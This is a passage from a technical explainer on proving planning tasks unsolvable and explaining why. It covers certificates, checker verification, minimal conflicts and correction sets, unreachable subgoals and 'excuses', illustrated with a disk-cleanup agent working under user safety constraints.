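On a task this small, the union of S and V would also have worked as an inductive certificate. The proof system is necessary when parts of the argument need different formats. If a search uses both h² and merge-and-shrink to detect dead ends, some dead ends need Horn or 2-CNF formulas and others need decision diagrams. The 2017 format could handle either heuristic alone but not both together. In the proof system, each dead end gets its own subproof in a suitable format. The proof then combines the dead ends into one dead set D and shows that every action applied in an explored state leads to another explored state or to D. For some pairs of formats, however, the checker has no efficient way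 to test whether one set contains another, which limits how formats can be mixed.

When a proof is invalid, the checker can identify the step that fails. This helped Eriksson and colleagues when they added proofs to Steinmetz and Hoffmann's planner, which learns from dead ends, and the checker rejected the proofs in two domains. The program turned out to use a stronger heuristic than the published one, which also took into account pairs of facts that cannot be true together. Once the proofs included these pairs, the checker accepted them. The reasons in the original proofs did not match what the program was doing, though the planner's answers were not necessarily wrong.

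### Certificates from property directed reachability

When property directed reachability proves a task unsolvable, the states outside its final layer form an inductive certificate, as they did in the earlier run on the full disk.

Eriksson and Helmert illustrate the method with a broken forklift that has to lift a crate. The planner's final layer consists of all states in which the crate is on top or the fork is raised. Neither is true at the start. The agent can put the crate on top only if the fork is raised, and nothing can raise the fork. The certificate needs only two conditions, "the crate is not on top" and "the fork is not raised", no matter what else the model contains.

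For ordinary STRIPS tasks, the layers have a form that the 2018 proof system can handle. They may not have this form if actions can require a fact to be false, as they often do after someone has compiled in a constraint such as "there is no copy on the server". The checker would then have to prove that certain arbitrary formulas are unsatisfiable. The planner's SAT solver has already proved this during the search, and nearly all SAT solvers can certify such results. Eriksson and Helmert extended the proof system so that the planner can include the solver's certificates in its own, and the checker can pass them to an existing SAT certificate checker. Their experiments used the version of the algorithm for ordinary STRIPS tasks, which needs no SAT solver, so they did not measure how large these nested certificates become.

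### What certificates cost

All three papers counted the tasks a planner could prove unsolvable, the tasks it could still prove unsolvable within the same time and memory limits while also writing a certificate, and the certificates a checker could then verify. Each test set had about 700 unsolvable tasks. The planners had 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory per task. The checker had 4 hours in the first two papers and 2 hours in the third.

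| Year | Planner | Proved without certificate | Proved with certificate | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A\* with hmax | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| 2017 | A\* with merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |
| 2018 | A\* with hmax | 211 | 168 | 167 |
| 2018 | A\* with merge-and-shrink | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| 2018 | A\* with h² | 183 | 177 | 177 |
| 2018 | A\* with merge-and-shrink and h² | 204 | 199 | 195 |
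| 2018 | Learning from dead ends | 385 | 386 | 383 |
| 2020 | Property directed reachability | 388 | 384 | 382 |

The 2017 rows use inductive certificates and the others use the proof system. Of the tasks that hmax could prove unsolvable, 58% ended with a verified certificate using inductive certificates, compared with 79% using the proof system. The proofs for merge-and-shrink were often much smaller than the corresponding inductive certificates, with the most extreme case being 60 KiB instead of 19.2 GiB.

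The last two planners lost almost nothing. The one extra task for the learning planner is probably due to small variations in running time. Both planners end their search with a compact reason why the task is unsolvable, so they don't have to document the search state by state. Certificates from property directed reachability were smaller than 0.5 MiB on average, and those for hmax and merge-and-shrink were up to 100,000 times larger on the same tasks.

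In the 2018 tests, almost every failed check was due to the time limit. When a certificate is unverified, it is therefore usually because the checker did not finish, and the planner's answer may well be correct. Even if the checker rejects a certificate, the task may still be unsolvable.

An agent that needs certificates could start with one of the two planners that produce them with little computation, but neither proved any of the 20 sliding-tile tasks unsolvable. Both hmax and merge-and-shrink did so for 10 of the tasks, and the checker verified the certificates.

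### Certificates that can count

Some claims involve numbers, such as "no plan costs less than 50". Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, propose certificates for such lower bounds. They use pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities of the form

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ A

where each xᵢ is 1 if some fact is true (or, if the constraint uses its negation, false) and 0 otherwise, and the other numbers are non-negative integers.

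Instead of a set of states, the certificate describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and the cost of getting there. To show that no plan costs less than B, the planner must prove three things:

1. The set contains the initial state with cost 0.
2. If the set contains a state with some cost, and an action leads from there to a new state with a total cost below B, then the set also contains the new state with the new cost.
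3. The set contains no goal state with a cost below B.

Suppose the user of the full disk sets no safety constraints but wants as few actions as possible, so each action costs 1. Let c be the cost so far, let r be the number of items removed from the disk, and let p be 1 if the package is installed and 0 if not. Consider all pairs that satisfy

c ≥ r + p and r ≥ 2p.

Both inequalities are true at the start, when all three numbers are 0. Removing an item raises c and r by 1, and uploading the photos raises only c. Installing the package raises c and p by 1, and is possible only after the agent removes at least two items, since no single item frees 4 GB. So no action can make either inequality false. In a goal state p is 1, so r is at least 2 and c is at least 3. Every plan therefore has at least three actions, and clearing the cache, deleting the photos and installing the package is a shortest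 plan. If the user had allowed only two actions, the same certificate would prove that this limit makes the task unsolvable.

The format can also be used to prove that no plan exists. A solvable task with n facts always has a plan with at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps, so if every action costs 1, proving that no plan costs less than 2ⁿ proves that the task is unsolvable. The certificate stores costs in binary, so this bound needs only about n digits.

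Dold and colleagues do not discuss dead-end potentials, but pseudo-Boolean constraints also seem well suited to them. In the pebbling puzzle, every reachable position has a total weight of 2. On a 4 × 4 board, multiplying all weights by 64 turns them into integers, and "the total weight is at least 128" becomes a single pseudo-Boolean constraint. No move can make it false, and no goal state has a total above 97, so this one inequality is a complete inductive certificate for the puzzle.

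A planner can log most of the proof while it searches. A\* search determines the cost of the best plan only at the end, so the planner uses placeholders for the bound and fills them in afterwards. VeriPB, an existing program also used for many other optimization problems, then checks the core of the proof. Dold and colleagues argue that logging slows down A\* by at most a constant factor when it uses hmax or projections with stored distances. They report no experiments, so the size of this factor in practice is not yet clear. They also leave open whether the format works as well for other planning methods.

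### Who checks the checker

A faulty checker could accept an invalid certificate. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge in their tutorial that checking the checker with another program only moves the problem to that program, and that "at some point we need to trust something". But checkers are often much simpler than planners, so it is realistic to verify them with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from a small set of rules.

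*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, the 2025 paper on tasks with overlapping actions, takes this approach. Its program translates the planning task into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A model checker then searches the network and produces a certificate that no goal state is reachable. A separate program checks the certificate, so users don't have to trust the model checker. The theorem prover Isabelle has verified both the translation and the certificate checker. The translation needs its own proof because an error there could lead to a valid certificate for the wrong task.

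Compiling safety constraints into a task carries the same risk. If the compiler omits a precondition, the compiled task is too permissive, but a certificate that it is unsolvable still holds for the original. If the compiler adds a precondition that is too strict, the compiled task may exclude safe plans, and the certificate then doesn't prove that the original is unsolvable. It is safer to give the checker the original task and constraints and have it enforce the constraints itself, as long as its method is simple enough to verify.

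Isabelle has also checked a 2026 formalization of the theory behind pseudo-Boolean certificates. The formalization includes the theorem that a task with a valid certificate has no plan below the stated cost, and the methods for producing certificates from A\* with hmax or projections. Language models wrote the formal proofs. A person guided them closely up to the main theorem but intervened little in the rest. Isabelle applies the same checks whoever writes a proof, so using language models does not make the individual steps less reliable. But Isabelle cannot determine whether the formal definitions match those in the original paper, so someone still has to compare them.

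### What a valid certificate leaves open

A checker compares the certificate only with the model of the task, so the certificate is still valid if the model omits the user's external drive. The checker also takes the constraints as written. The user may have meant C2 to allow encrypted backups on an outside server but worded it as a ban on all uploads. In that case, the agent could have installed the package in a way the user would have accepted, and checking the certificate would not reveal this.

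Certificates are also poor explanations. Many are decision diagrams or lists of thousands of formulas that only a program can read. The certificate for the full disk has just five conditions, but none of the four constraints appears in it, so the user cannot tell from it which ones to reconsider. One of its conditions is that the compiler is on the disk. The certificate would still be valid without this condition, so a condition in a certificate need not be part of the reason the task is unsolvable.

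## Finding which constraints conflict, and explaining it

To find out which of the four safety constraints on the full disk make the task unsolvable, the agent can rerun the planner with some of them left out. Each run shows whether the task is solvable under the remaining constraints. As before, these runs are only for diagnosis.

### The conflicts on the full disk

A minimal conflict is a set of constraints that together make the task unsolvable, while dropping any one of them makes it solvable. Researchers also call it a minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS. The full disk has two:

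- {C1, C2, C3}: C1 and C2 together keep the photos on the disk, and C3 keeps the logs. The agent can still remove the cache and the compiler, which frees 2 GB of the 4 GB it needs.
- {C1, C2, C4}: The photos and the compiler stay. Removing the cache and the logs frees 3 GB.

The conflicting sets {C1, C2, C3} and {C1, C2, C4} are both minimal, because dropping any constraint from either set reopens one of the three routes to the goal. Dropping C1 reopens the first route, and dropping C2 reopens the second. Dropping C3 from {C1, C2, C3} or C4 from {C1, C2, C4} reopens the third, which satisfies both C1 and C2.

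The set of all four constraints also makes the task unsolvable, but it is not minimal. If the agent reported that all four conflict, the report would be true, but the user might conclude that dropping any one of them would help, when dropping the logs constraint alone would not.

### Correction sets

A minimal correction set is a set of constraints whose removal makes the task solvable, with no smaller set inside it that would do. The full disk has three, one for each route to the goal:

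| Correction set | How the agent then frees 4 GB | Shared with {C1, C2, C3} | Shared with {C1, C2, C4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {C1} | Clear the cache, delete the photos | C1 | C1 |
| {C2} | Clear the cache, upload the photos, delete them from the disk | C2 | C2 |
| {C3, C4} | Clear the cache, delete the logs and the compiler | C3 | C4 |

Every correction set must share at least one constraint with every conflict, because the task stays unsolvable while any conflict remains. For example, if the user withdraws only C3, the conflict {C1, C2, C4} still makes the task unsolvable.

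Conversely, if the task is solvable without any constraints, withdrawing at least one constraint from every minimal conflict is always enough to allow a plan. Any set of constraints that makes such a task unsolvable contains a minimal conflict, which the agent can find by dropping constraints until dropping any other would make the task solvable. So if no minimal conflict remains intact, the remaining constraints allow a plan.

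A hitting set shares at least one member with each of several other sets. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts, and vice versa. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation in a system that explains why a user's goals cannot all be achieved. The system answers "Why is the task unsolvable?" with conflicts and "How can I make the task solvable?" with correction sets.

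To find the correction sets this way, the agent needs all the conflicts. If it knew only {C1, C2, C4}, it might suggest withdrawing C4, and the user would give up the compiler but still be unable to achieve the goal.

If the package needed 10 GB, the task would be unsolvable even without constraints, so the only minimal conflict would be the empty set. No set can share a member with the empty set, so there would be no correction set.

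### Finding one conflict

The simplest algorithm drops one constraint at a time. If the task is still unsolvable, the constraint stays out. If it becomes solvable, the constraint goes back in. On the full disk, after a first call has shown that all four constraints together make the task unsolvable, the algorithm needs four more:

| Constraint dropped | Constraints tested | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
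| C1 | C2, C3, C4 | Solvable | Put C1 back |
| C2 | C1, C3, C4 | Solvable | Put C2 back |
| C3 | C1, C2, C4 | Unsolvable | Leave C3 out |
| C4 | C1, C2 | Solvable | Put C4 back |

The result is {C1, C2, C4}. If the algorithm had tried C4 before C3, it would have found {C1, C2, C3}. For n constraints, the algorithm makes n calls after the first.

Each call may be a hard planning problem, so reducing the number of calls helps. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, does this by divide and conquer. It splits the constraints into two halves, A and B. With all of A in force, it looks for the part of B needed for a conflict. It then keeps only that part of B and looks for the part of A needed with it. Each search splits its half in the same way. If the constraints already in force make the task unsolvable, the algorithm needs only one call to discard all the constraints it was about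 to examine.

On the full disk, with C1 and C2 in one half and C3 and C4 in the other, the calls after the first are:

1. {C1, C2} is solvable, so the conflict needs something from the other half.
2. {C1, C2, C3} is unsolvable, so C3 is enough and C4 can go.
3. {C3} is solvable, so the conflict also needs something from the first half.
4. {C1, C3} is solvable, so C2 is needed.
5. {C2, C3} is solvable, so C1 is needed.

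This gives {C1, C2, C3} after five calls, one more than dropping constraints one at a time. QuickXplain does better when there are many constraints and few of them conflict. For n constraints and a conflict of size k, it needs at most about

2k · log₂(n/k) + 2k

calls. With 64 constraints and a conflict between two of them, that is 24 calls instead of 64. If the conflict involves 32 of the 64, the bound rises to 128, and dropping constraints one at a time is the safer choice.

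### Finding all of them

An agent could find every conflict and correction set by testing every subset of the constraints, but the number of subsets doubles with each constraint. MARCO, an algorithm from constraint reasoning, avoids most of these tests by keeping a record of the subsets whose answer it can already infer. It repeats these steps:

1. Use a SAT solver to pick a subset that the record does not cover, and run the planner on it.
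2. If the task is unsolvable, drop constraints until the subset is a minimal conflict. Record that every larger set containing this conflict is also unsolvable.
3. If the task is solvable, add constraints until no more can be added without making it unsolvable. The constraints left over form a minimal correction set. Record that every subset of the solvable set is also solvable.

The algorithm stops when the record covers every subset.

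On the full disk, the five calls in the one-at-a-time search determine whether 15 of the 16 subsets are solvable. For example, the plan for {C2, C3, C4} also works for every subset of those three. A sixth call shows that the remaining subset, {C1, C2, C3}, is unsolvable, and the earlier plans show that dropping any one of its constraints makes it solvable. The agent now knows both conflicts and all three correction sets.

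Any method that relies only on planner calls would have needed at least five. Each of the two conflicts needs its own proof, because the result for any other set doesn't imply it. Each correction set also needs its own plan, because no single plan can respect all the constraints that two different correction sets leave in force.

The number of conflicts can be very large. Suppose a full disk holds 20 files of 1 GB each, a separate constraint protects each file, and the package needs 11 GB. Protecting any 10 files leaves only 10 GB to free, while protecting 9 leaves enough. There are therefore 184,756 minimal conflicts, one for each set of 10 constraints, and 167,960 minimal correction sets, one for each set of 11. Listing them wouldn't help the user, who only needs to know that at least 11 of the 20 files must be deleted.

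### The assumption behind these algorithms

All three algorithms assume that adding a constraint never makes an unsolvable task solvable. Without this assumption, C1 might be needed when an algorithm puts it back but not after the algorithm removes other constraints, and MARCO could not infer anything about subsets it had not tested.

Safety constraints satisfy the assumption because they only remove plans. A rule that also grants a permission may violate it, because the permission can add plans. Suppose the user writes "keep the logs, but you may compress them", and the model includes the compression action only when this rule is in force. Adding the rule could then free enough space to make the task solvable. Splitting the rule in two fixes this. The permission becomes part of the task, and only the ban on deleting the logs remains a constraint.

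### When the planner answers "unknown"

The algorithms also assume that every planner call returns "solvable" or "unsolvable". If the planner runs out of time after the agent has dropped a constraint, the agent has to guess which answer is correct, and the two guesses lead to different errors.

If the planner times out after the agent removes a constraint, the agent can treat "unknown" as "solvable" and put the constraint back. The final set is then still a proven conflict, but it may not be minimal. For example, if the planner timed out on both {C1, C2, C4} and {C1, C2, C3}, the agent would report all four constraints.

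The agent can also treat "unknown" as "unsolvable" and leave the constraint out. This is more dangerous, because the final set may not be a conflict. Suppose the planner times out on {C2, C3, C4}, which does have a plan, and the agent leaves out C1. The agent will then report a subset of {C2, C3, C4}, but no such subset makes the task unsolvable. A user who trusted the report might give up the logs, although C1, C2 and C4 would still block the installation.

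Enumeration may also miss conflicts if the planner cannot determine whether the goal is achievable under some subset of the constraints. A correction set computed from the incomplete list may then leave a conflict unresolved. The agent can catch this error by running the planner without the constraints in the proposed correction set. If the planner finds a plan, removing those constraints is enough, though removing fewer might also have worked.

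An agent can attach evidence to its explanation. To show that a set of k constraints is a minimal conflict, it needs one unsolvability certificate for the whole set and k plans, each satisfying all but one of the constraints. For {C1, C2, C4}, that means one certificate and three plans. To show that a set of k constraints is a minimal correction set, it needs one plan that works without them and k certificates, each showing that reinstating a different one of the constraints makes the task unsolvable again. If a timeout leaves any of these missing, the agent can say which part of its claim it has not proved.

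### Conflicts between plan properties

Much of the planning research on conflicts considers users who want more than the available fuel or time allows. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) analyze dependencies between plan properties, which are yes-or-no features of a whole plan. A typical dependency has the form "every plan with all the properties in X lacks at least one of the properties in Y". This is true exactly when no plan has all the properties in X and Y. The smallest sets of properties that no plan can have together, called minimal unsolvable goal subsets, therefore yield all the dependencies.

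*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents a web tool built around this analysis. In its example, two trucks with three units of fuel each have to deliver packages around a small town, and driving each stretch of road uses one unit. The user has listed 11 properties. Some are deliveries, but one forbids the red truck from using the road between the cafe and the packing station, which is effectively a safety constraint. The tool turns each property into an extra goal, so it can treat wishes and constraints the same way.

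The example has ten minimal conflicts. One is between the ban on the road and the wish to have the same truck carry packages 0 and 2. If the user asks why the plan uses that road, the tool can report that avoiding it would mean using different trucks for the two packages.

These analyses take time. In tests on tasks adapted from the planning competitions, Eifler and colleagues found it "reasonably feasible" to compute all the dependencies, and much more effective to compute only those relevant to one user question. In a doctoral thesis, Eifler compares algorithms that search through sets of goals with algorithms that search through states, and concludes that they scale about as well as oversubscription planning, in which a planner looks for the best set of goals it can achieve. To handle larger tasks, Eifler, Fišer and colleagues approximate the conflicts in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning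 with Goal-Conflict Explanations*. An approximate conflict calls for the same caution as one that depends on "unknown" answers.

When goals conflict, the user is also left wondering why. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022), in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, explain such conflicts in terms of deadlines and resources, for example by stating that all the goals could be achieved together if the deadline were an hour later.

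### Do conflicts help people plan?

Eifler and Hoffmann tested their tool on six planning researchers from their own group. Each property was worth one to three points, and participants had up to ten attempts to find a combination of properties with a high total, out of a maximum of 14. Three participants could ask why a plan lacked some property, and all of them reached 9 points, after 6.3 attempts on average. Of the three who could not ask, one gave up after five attempts, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points.

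With so few participants, all of whom already knew the method, this is only a hint that the explanations help. More telling, almost all of them began by choosing properties that no plan could satisfy together, and most complained that the tool could not yet explain why such a choice was unsolvable.

Fouilhé and colleagues ran a much larger study with 131 members of the public, who planned a family's afternoon. The task had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal correction sets. A method that relied only on planner calls would need at least 537 calls, which is probably why the researchers computed all the explanations in advance. Each participant had 15 minutes to find the most valuable set of compatible goals.

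The study compared two ways of presenting the same conflicts. In one group, 65 people chose from a fixed list of questions and received answers from templates. In the other, 66 people could write questions in their own words. A language model translated these into formal queries, a conventional program supplied the conflicts, and the language model put the results into sentences.

The group using templates scored 20.5 out of 27 points and the group using the language model scored 20.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the language model group rated the explanations as more helpful. Within that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, though they may simply have been more motivated.

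The researchers checked 100 of the translated questions by hand and found 91 correct. They did not check whether the language model summarized the conflicts correctly. If a summary of {C1, C2, C4} left out C2, for example, it could mislead users even if the planner had found the right conflict. The study also had no group without explanations, because an earlier study had found that conflicts worked better than no explanation.

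### Naming a step the agent cannot reach

Conflicts explain a failure in terms of the constraints. An alternative is to name something that every plan would have to achieve and that the agent cannot achieve. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, start from the observation that people tend to break a problem into subgoals. An unsolvable task has no plans from which to read off subgoals, so they take them from a relaxed task:

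1. Leave out some of the facts in the model until the task becomes solvable. A user who expected a plan may be overlooking some of the same facts.
2. Put facts back until the task becomes unsolvable again. These are the facts the user needs to hear about.
3. Go back one step, to a version that still has a plan, and find its landmarks (the conditions every plan must achieve).
4. Test the landmarks in the fuller, unsolvable version, in the order in which a plan would have to achieve them. Report the first one that the agent cannot achieve.

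The explanation is sound because every plan for the full task also works in the relaxed task, so it must achieve the relaxed task's landmarks. If the agent cannot achieve one of them, there is no plan. Sometimes the agent can achieve every intermediate landmark, and then the method can only identify the goal itself as unachievable.

In the full-disk example, suppose the relaxed task leaves out whether the server has a copy of the photos. The compiled version of C1 lets the agent delete the photos only if the server has a copy, and the relaxed task drops this condition. The agent can then solve the task by clearing the cache, deleting the photos and installing the package. C3 and C4 still protect the logs and the compiler, so every plan must remove the photos from the disk. Once the condition is restored, the agent cannot remove them. It could tell the user: "To make room, I would have to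 remove the photos from the disk, but I may only do that if there is a copy elsewhere, and I am not allowed to upload one."

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on five standard planning domains, making each task unsolvable by adding a constraint that ruled out one of its landmarks. Average times ranged from less than a second for elevators to about six minutes for rovers. Because a single added constraint was responsible in every case, the tests don't show how well the explanations work when several constraints conflict only in combination.

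They also asked crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to read a dialogue in which one person explains to another why a delivery is impossible, and to choose the best explanation. In one experiment, the options were the unachievable subgoal, the subgoal with one failed plan, and three failed plans without the subgoal. Of the 39 people whose answers counted, about 95% chose one of the two options that included the subgoal.

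The other experiment was less conclusive. Sixty people chose among three explanations: the subgoal alone, the subgoal with one failed plan, and the failed plan alone. About 75% chose an option with the subgoal, but random choices would have given 67%. About 69% chose an option with the failed plan, so it seems to have been nearly as popular as the subgoal. Both experiments measured which explanation people liked, not whether it helped them understand the failure better.

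### Waypoints for robots and vehicles

Sarwar and Ray apply the same idea to hybrid systems. Their method first ignores the continuous part, such as the battery's charge. It lists every route from the start to the goal within the permitted number of actions, and finds the longest sequence of places that all these routes visit in the same order. These places are the waypoints. With the continuous part restored, a model checker then tests the waypoints in order until it finds one that is unreachable.

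In one example, a rover on a five-by-five grid has to collect soil and rock samples and drive to its base. The method finds seven waypoints between the start and the base, and the rover can reach the first five. The sixth lies just beyond two uphill cells, where the rover uses three units of charge per cell instead of one. An engineer can infer that the rover starts with too little charge to get past the slope.

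The method took between 0.03 and 25 seconds on small test problems with at most 100 locations. It scales poorly because the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of actions allowed. When the rover's limit rose from 12 actions to 20, the number of routes rose from 3 to 34,361 and memory use from 7.5 MB to 472 MB.

A higher limit can also remove waypoints, because it allows detours around them. In a warehouse with 36 cells, a limit of 12 actions gave six waypoints, but a limit of 17 gave only four. In two of the other domains, the routes shared only the start and the goal, so the explanation was just that the goal was unreachable. Sarwar and Ray did not test the explanations on users.

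Sarwar's thesis also describes a method closer to minimal conflicts. It picks a route, writes the physical conditions along it as linear inequalities and searches for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of inequalities that cannot all be true together but could be if any one were removed. For a rover, such a set could combine the initial charge, the route length and the battery's drain rate.

### Choosing an explanation for the reader

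None of these studies directly compares conflicts and unreachable subgoals as explanations, so any advice about which to use is based partly on what each contains.

The user who set the constraints usually wants to know what they can do about the failure. Correction sets suit this user best, especially if the agent describes the resulting plans in ordinary words. In the full-disk example, the agent could say that the package will fit if the user lets it permanently delete the photos, move them to an outside server, or delete both the logs and the compiler. The agent should not present these choices as equally good merely because each is minimal.

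A conflict is more useful when the user already has an alternative in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. About 90% were of the form "Why this rather than that?" The participants were asking about existing plans, but someone whose request has failed may well think the same way. If the user whose disk is full asks, "Why can't you just delete the compiler?", the answer is the conflict {C1, C2, C3}, because those three constraints leave the agent 2 GB short even with the compiler gone.

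Someone who maintains the planner's model needs to find out whether the goal is really unachievable, and an unreachable subgoal or waypoint is often a better clue than a list of conflicting constraints. If the model omits the user's external drive, such a list encourages the user to give up a constraint, while an explanation that the photos cannot leave the disk without an upload is more likely to make someone point out the drive on the desk.

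## Finding the smallest change to the situation

An agent that proposes a correction set asks the user to give up at least one constraint. The user may prefer to keep them all and change the situation instead. To suggest how, the agent has to work out which changes to the initial facts would make a plan possible.

Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues call such a change an excuse in *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (2010). They had been working on a household robot whose sensors often failed, for instance by missing an object on a table. If the robot needed that object to carry out an order, its planner found no plan, and the robot could report only that it had failed. A more useful report would be that the robot could tidy the kitchen table if the kitchen door were unlocked.

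### What counts as an excuse

An unsolvable task may become solvable through a change to the goal, the actions or the initial state. Göbelbecker and colleagues consider only the initial state. Few people would accept "I could do it if you wanted less" as an excuse, and there are far more ways to change the actions, which is a matter for domain repair. An excuse may change initial facts and add new objects, with two restrictions:

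- It may not delete objects. Changing an object's properties almost always has the same effect.
- It may not change a fact that contributes to the goal, meaning one that can turn some non-goal state into a goal state. Otherwise "if the goal were already achieved" would excuse every failure.

In the paper's main example, a robot in room 0 must reach room 1. Door 1 leads from room 0 to room 1, door 2 leads from room 0 to room 2, and both are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2, and the key to door 2 is in room 1. Each key is behind the door that the other one opens, so the task is unsolvable.

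An excuse may not change the robot's position, because the goal concerns that position. It may unlock a door, move a key to room 0, put a key in the robot's hand or add a new key. The model stores each key's location as one variable with one value, so moving a key also removes it from its old location. If the model used a separate yes-or-no fact for each room instead, an excuse could leave the key in two rooms at once.

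### Acceptable, good and perfect excuses

An excuse is acceptable if no other excuse makes only some of its changes. Moving both keys to room 0 would let the robot in, but this excuse is not acceptable, because moving either key is enough. (With the key to door 2, the robot can fetch the key to door 1.)

Some acceptable excuses raise another question. If the robot says it could enter if door 1 were unlocked, the user may ask why it doesn't unlock the door. Göbelbecker and colleagues therefore define when one excuse explains another. They take a plan that works under the first excuse and replace the original task's goal with everything the plan needs at the start. If the second excuse is acceptable for this new task, it is at least as good as the first, because once the second change is made, the agent can bring about the first by itself. The second excuse is better if the reverse does not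 hold.

Suppose no key to door 1 exists. Then "if there were a key to door 1 in room 0" is better than "if door 1 were unlocked", because the robot can use the key to unlock the door, but an unlocked door doesn't provide a key.

An excuse is normally good if no other excuse is better. In the original example, however, the comparison is circular. If door 2 were unlocked, the robot could fetch the key to door 1, enter room 1 and pick up the key to door 2. If it already had the key to door 2, it could unlock door 2. Each excuse therefore explains the other. Göbelbecker and colleagues also count excuses in such a circle as good, although adding a new key would formally be better still. Their definition seems to include the unlocked door 1 in the circle as well, since the key to door 2 is behind it, even though they describe that excuse as unsatisfactory.

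To choose among good excuses, someone assigns a weight to each possible change and adds up the weights of the changes in each excuse. A good excuse with the lowest total is called perfect.

### Using a planner to find excuses

An ordinary cost-optimal planner can search for excuses once the task includes some extra actions:

1. For each fact that a good excuse might change, add an action that changes it. Add a few spare objects too, with actions that bring them into use.
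2. Add a fact called "started", which is false at first. Every change action requires it to be false, and every ordinary action makes it true.
3. Multiply the price of every change by a number α, chosen as an upper bound on the length of a plan for the original task.
4. Run the planner and split its plan at the first ordinary action. The changes before that point are the excuse, and the remaining actions are a plan that would work if the excuse were true.

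The "started" fact stops the planner from changing the world halfway through the plan, when the changes would no longer describe a different starting situation. The multiplier makes any reduction in changes outweigh any reduction in ordinary actions, so the planner doesn't pick a larger excuse just because it leads to a shorter plan.

Göbelbecker and colleagues prove that an optimal plan always gives an acceptable excuse, and that the excuse is perfect if it changes only static facts, which no action can change. If the excuse changes anything else, their program works backward, turning the starting conditions of the plan it found into a new goal and searching for an excuse for that goal. If it finds no further excuse, it stops and keeps the last one. If the excuses begin to repeat, it stops and takes the lowest-cost excuse in the cycle. This method can miss a perfect excuse because an excuse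 that explains another may have a higher cost.

### Why good excuses are usually outside the agent's control

If an excuse changes a fact that the agent could change itself, something else must have stopped the agent from changing it. Removing that obstacle is usually a better excuse. Repeating this reasoning leads to static facts, such as which door a key opens or whether two rooms are connected.

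The paper proves that good excuses make only changes of this kind if three conditions hold:

- No variables depend on each other in a circle.
- The agent could in principle move every changeable variable from any relevant value to any other.
- Setting a static fact so as to enable one action never blocks another.

A similar result holds if there are circles, except that a good excuse may also change a variable on a circle, as in the example with the two keys. Many planning domains meet these conditions only in part, but Göbelbecker and colleagues report that this is usually enough for a planner to ignore all other changes, which saves a lot of time without losing much quality.

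Filling in a missing value often counts as a static change too, because in most domains no action gives a value to a variable that has none. The robot's overlooked object is an example, because the model has no location for it.

The result also makes excuses a natural basis for asking for help, because a good excuse usually involves something the agent can't do but someone else might be able to.

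### How hard it is to find an excuse

No algorithm can determine in every case whether an excuse exists if excuses may add any number of new objects. This result applies to DATALOG planning, the paper's first-order setting, in which actions are general rules about objects. The proof uses new objects as the tape cells of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. An excuse exists exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can always determine. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, a recent survey by Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), covers a related result for actions that can create objects while a plan runs. With such actions, no algorithm can always determine that a task is unsolvable.

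With at most polynomially many new objects, deciding whether an excuse exists is as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, which is PSPACE-complete for propositional tasks. A program can guess a changed initial state and check whether a plan exists from it, and the guessing does not take the problem outside PSPACE.

Conversely, a program that detects excuses can decide whether a plan exists. For any task whose goal is not already true, we add the precondition "the power is on" to every action and create two versions, one that starts with the power on and one that starts with it off. The original task has a plan exactly when the power-off version has an excuse and the power-on version has none. If the power-on version has no excuse, either it is already solvable or no change would help. The excuse for the power-off version rules out the second possibility.

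### How well it worked

To test the method, Göbelbecker and colleagues took 17 solvable tasks from the Logistics, Rovers and Storage competition domains. They made each one unsolvable by deleting random initial facts, or whole objects that every plan needed. They did this four times, each time starting from the previous damaged version, which gave 68 unsolvable tasks. Changing a value had a weight of 1, and filling in a missing one had a weight of 0.5. The planner had 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory per task.

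A fast search that accepts any change to the situation that makes the goal achievable found one for 60 of the 68 tasks, while an optimal search that guarantees the smallest such change succeeded on 29. On 21 of those 29 tasks, the fast search's change was as small as the optimal one.

A second experiment extended the circle of keys to more rooms. The best excuse always had a penalty of 1, but the program needed more backward steps to find it as the number of rooms grew. The table shows some results from both experiments.

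| Task | Fast search | Optimal search |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics 8, after one round of deletions | 1.27 s, price 1 | 277 s, price 1 |
| Logistics 8, after four rounds | 0.96 s, price 5.5 | 1,760 s, price 4.5 |
| Rovers 4, after two rounds | 68.6 s, price 5 | 22 s, price 2 |
| Storage 10, after four rounds | 257 s, price 4 | No excuse found |
| Keys, 5 rooms | 1.75 s, price 1 | 4.23 s, price 1 |
| Keys, 12 rooms | 72.65 s, price 2 | 1,175 s, price 1 |
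| Keys, 16 rooms | 822 s, price 2 | No excuse found |

More deletions had little effect on the fast search but usually slowed the optimal one. Göbelbecker and colleagues suggest that each round of deletions greatly increases the number of acceptable excuses, which makes it harder to find the optimal excuse but no harder to find an acceptable one.

The change actions themselves also slow the search. A planner can normally simplify a task by treating fixed facts, such as which places are connected, as constants, but it can't do this with facts that an excuse may change. On the largest Storage task, the fast search took 23 minutes to find a plan even before anything had been deleted.

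The fast search looks like the better choice for an agent with a user waiting. An excuse that is larger than necessary may take the user some extra effort, but it still makes the task solvable. The experiments didn't test whether people find the excuses sensible.

### An external drive for the full disk

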